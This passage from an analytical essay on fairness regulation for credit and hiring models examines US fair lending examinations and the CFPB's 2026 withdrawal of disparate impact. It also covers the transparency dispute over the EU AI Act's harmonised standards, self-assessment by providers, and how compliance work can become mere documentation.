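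Even when a search finds a fairer model, the lender may not adopt it, because the fair lending team advises and business executives decide whether the model is worth its cost. One engineer said that company policy allowed an executive to decline it as long as the business accepted the legal risk. One lawyer doubted that anyone expected lenders to make decisions that lose money. Members of fair lending teams sometimes resorted to shame. One recalled asking colleagues, "would you really want your grandmother to know that we were doing this?"

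### Why examinations matter more than lawsuits

Most interviewees said that lenders do this work because of their regulators. In American employment law, an agency mainly waits for someone to complain, whereas financial regulators can routinely visit a lender, ask how it tests its models and order improvements, whether or not they suspect discrimination. A lawyer at one institution said that it worried more about regulators than about lawsuits because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lawyer added that it searched for alternatives and documented its searches more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to prepare for court.

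This makes sense because a refused applicant cannot see how the lender's model treated other applicants, so she rarely has grounds to sue for discrimination. An examiner can ask the lender for those figures.

Examinations also set the limits of the work. One engineer said lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law also protects other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) indicated that lenders could estimate race from surnames and addresses, many adopted the method. Black and colleagues argue that having an approved method then discouraged lenders from asking borrowers to state their race.

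Regulators said much less about which fairness measure to use or how much performance to give up. Some teams used this freedom to try better methods, while others treated it as permission to do as little as possible. A detailed standard would help with the teams doing the minimum, but it might hold back the teams trying better methods.

The study includes nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional contacts. People who work on fair lending may also exaggerate how much their employers do. But many participants complained about their employers at length, which makes the account more believable.

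### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

The interviews took place before April 2026, when the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its lending rule. Two lawsuits now challenge that decision. Black and colleagues point out that the removal changes the agency's position but does not determine what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, is a separate law.

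The agency changed its practice before it changed the rule. In a memo, it said it would not carry out bias examinations or enforcement "based solely on statistical evidence". Because disparate impact appears as a statistical difference, this largely ended the examinations that interviewees had described as their main reason for testing. A presidential executive order had meanwhile suggested that liability for disparate impact violates the Constitution.

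Nobody yet knows how many lenders will reduce their programmes. Some reduction seems likely, since one lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and others said similar things. But lenders also have reasons to be cautious about cutting back. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives borrowers five years to sue, so a lender that stops testing in 2027 could have to defend that year's refusals in 2032, before different judges and under a different administration. Several states also keep their own rules.

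The episode is a warning to Europe about relying on a regulator's discretion, because a memo was enough to stop the American examinations. The AI Act's duties are in a regulation that only the EU's lawmakers can change, although those lawmakers postponed the main duties before they took effect.

### Who decides what counts as fair

Critics object that standards bodies are private organisations with no mandate to settle moral questions. For example, a paragraph in a standard about which error rate to equalise determines whether rejected borrowers or future defaulters bear more of the mistakes, even though it looks technical.

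Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It had asked the Commission which organisations the experts on the AI committee worked for, and for the minutes of one working group. The Commission replied that it did not hold documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. The group argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, the minutes and the working documents made public. It also wanted more balanced representation of society.

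The group's legal argument was that the public should be able to see who writes harmonised standards, because the EU's Court of Justice treated them as part of EU law in a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*.

The European Commission answered that drafting standards is a private activity, "market driven and consensus-based". Seven of its officials observe the committee but do not vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission also checks that a finished standard fits the law and can refuse to cite it. EU governments and the European Parliament can object after the Commission cites a standard. But the Commission says it cannot interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

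In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting about whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). In her decision of 25 November, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more.

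She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standard-setting more open. Her office announced this two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so the critics have not gained a right to the minutes.

Supporters of the process can point to the outside groups that have taken part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that ANEC, which represents European consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Trade unions have also commented on the draft about bias. Public comment periods help, but commenting on a finished draft carries less weight than working with the experts as they write it.

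The Commission's division between legal and technical content works well for the strength of a bolt but badly for fairness, where a technical choice is often also a moral one. prEN 18283 partly avoids this problem by leaving the choice of measure to each provider. That addresses the complaint that a private committee imposes its values, but it lets a company with a financial interest in the outcome decide. A better division would have standards bodies set methods, such as how to calculate a margin of error, and have lawmakers or sector regulators decide which errors matter most in lending, hiring or welfare.

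### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, and Napolitano adds that a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company running the test would lose sales from a bad result.

A provider that claims this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Digital Omnibus reduced what the registration must contain but kept the duty to register.

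The lending study suggests that self-assessment can work if somebody checks it often enough. American lenders test their own models more seriously than most companies do because an examiner may ask for the results. The AI Act gives the job of checking banks to the national financial supervisors who already inspect them, so European credit models could end up under something like the American system as it was before 2025.

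Oversight of hiring software is weaker. Few labour regulators have staff who can examine a model. The EU's AI Office now has inspection powers, including on-site visits, but according to Orrick, these cover only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A small supplier that trains its own model to rank applicants falls outside both groups. Finding problems in its software will still depend on someone like Derek Mobley, or on a researcher or campaign group that decides to look.

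### Whether a standard can take account of context

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that fairness research often fails because it treats a model as separate from the people and institutions around it. They described five mistakes, which they called traps.

One mistake is to draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. An examiner who tested Earnest's model but ignored its green card rule would make this mistake. Another is to assume that a system designed for one setting will work in another. Researchers may also assume that a formula captures everything people mean by fairness, including whether they had a chance to object. They may overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people who use it, as when loan officers stop reading files because a score is available. And they may never ask whether the problem needed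 technology, which was the Participation Council's complaint in Amsterdam.

This criticism is correct about formulas, since equal true positive rates cannot show whether an applicant had a fair hearing. It applies less to standards, because they can require more than formulas, such as a test of the whole chain from first rule to final decision, or a meeting with the people affected before the design is fixed.

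The current European drafts do this only in part, since prEN 18283 does not require tests of real-world outcomes. Reuse is a larger problem, because a supplier that passes an assessment once can sell the system to hundreds of employers, whose applicants may be very different. The pymetrics data showed that a tool can look acceptable overall and still fail at particular employers. Each deployer should therefore repeat the comparison between groups on its own applicants, at least for uses as consequential as hiring.

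### When compliance becomes display

The most damaging objection comes from people inside the companies that comply. Black and colleagues found that much fair lending work went into showing regulators that a lender had made an effort. If a model had unequal effects, staff typically wrote a memo or slide deck to justify it. One engineer saw a large gap between wanting to show that the company had searched for a better model and wanting to find one.

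At one lawyer's institution, staff often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because they were not sure what they would change. Other lenders accepted no loss of performance, so their searches had almost no chance of succeeding. One interviewee had heard model builders argue that a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy was meaningful.

A standard that mainly requires documents could make this worse. The duty to publish in New York's Local Law 144 has achieved little because employers can decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

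Even a defensive memo has some value. According to one interviewee, the lender must state in it whether it found any workable alternatives and, if it rejected them, why. This record lets an examiner, a court or a later manager challenge the lender's reasons, which they could not do if the search were undocumented. But the memo is only for show if its author can be confident that no one with any power will read it.

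Lenders can also more easily find excuses when they set the terms afterwards. An outside vendor gave an example involving the KS statistic, which measures how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. It is the largest difference, at any score, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below that score. If 70% of defaulters and 20% of repayers score below 600, and no other score separates them better, the KS is 0.50. Some model builders with a model at 0.50 rejected alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40 because none reached 0.50.

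Those alternatives are 2%, 4% and 20% worse. The same vendor observed that lenders let a model in use deteriorate by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it. A standard could require a lender to set one tolerance before the search begins and apply it both to models in use and to fairer alternatives. With a 5% tolerance, the lender would have to consider the models at 0.49 and 0.48. If it rejected a fairer one, it would have to explain to an examiner why it would not adopt a model that performs well enough to stay in use.
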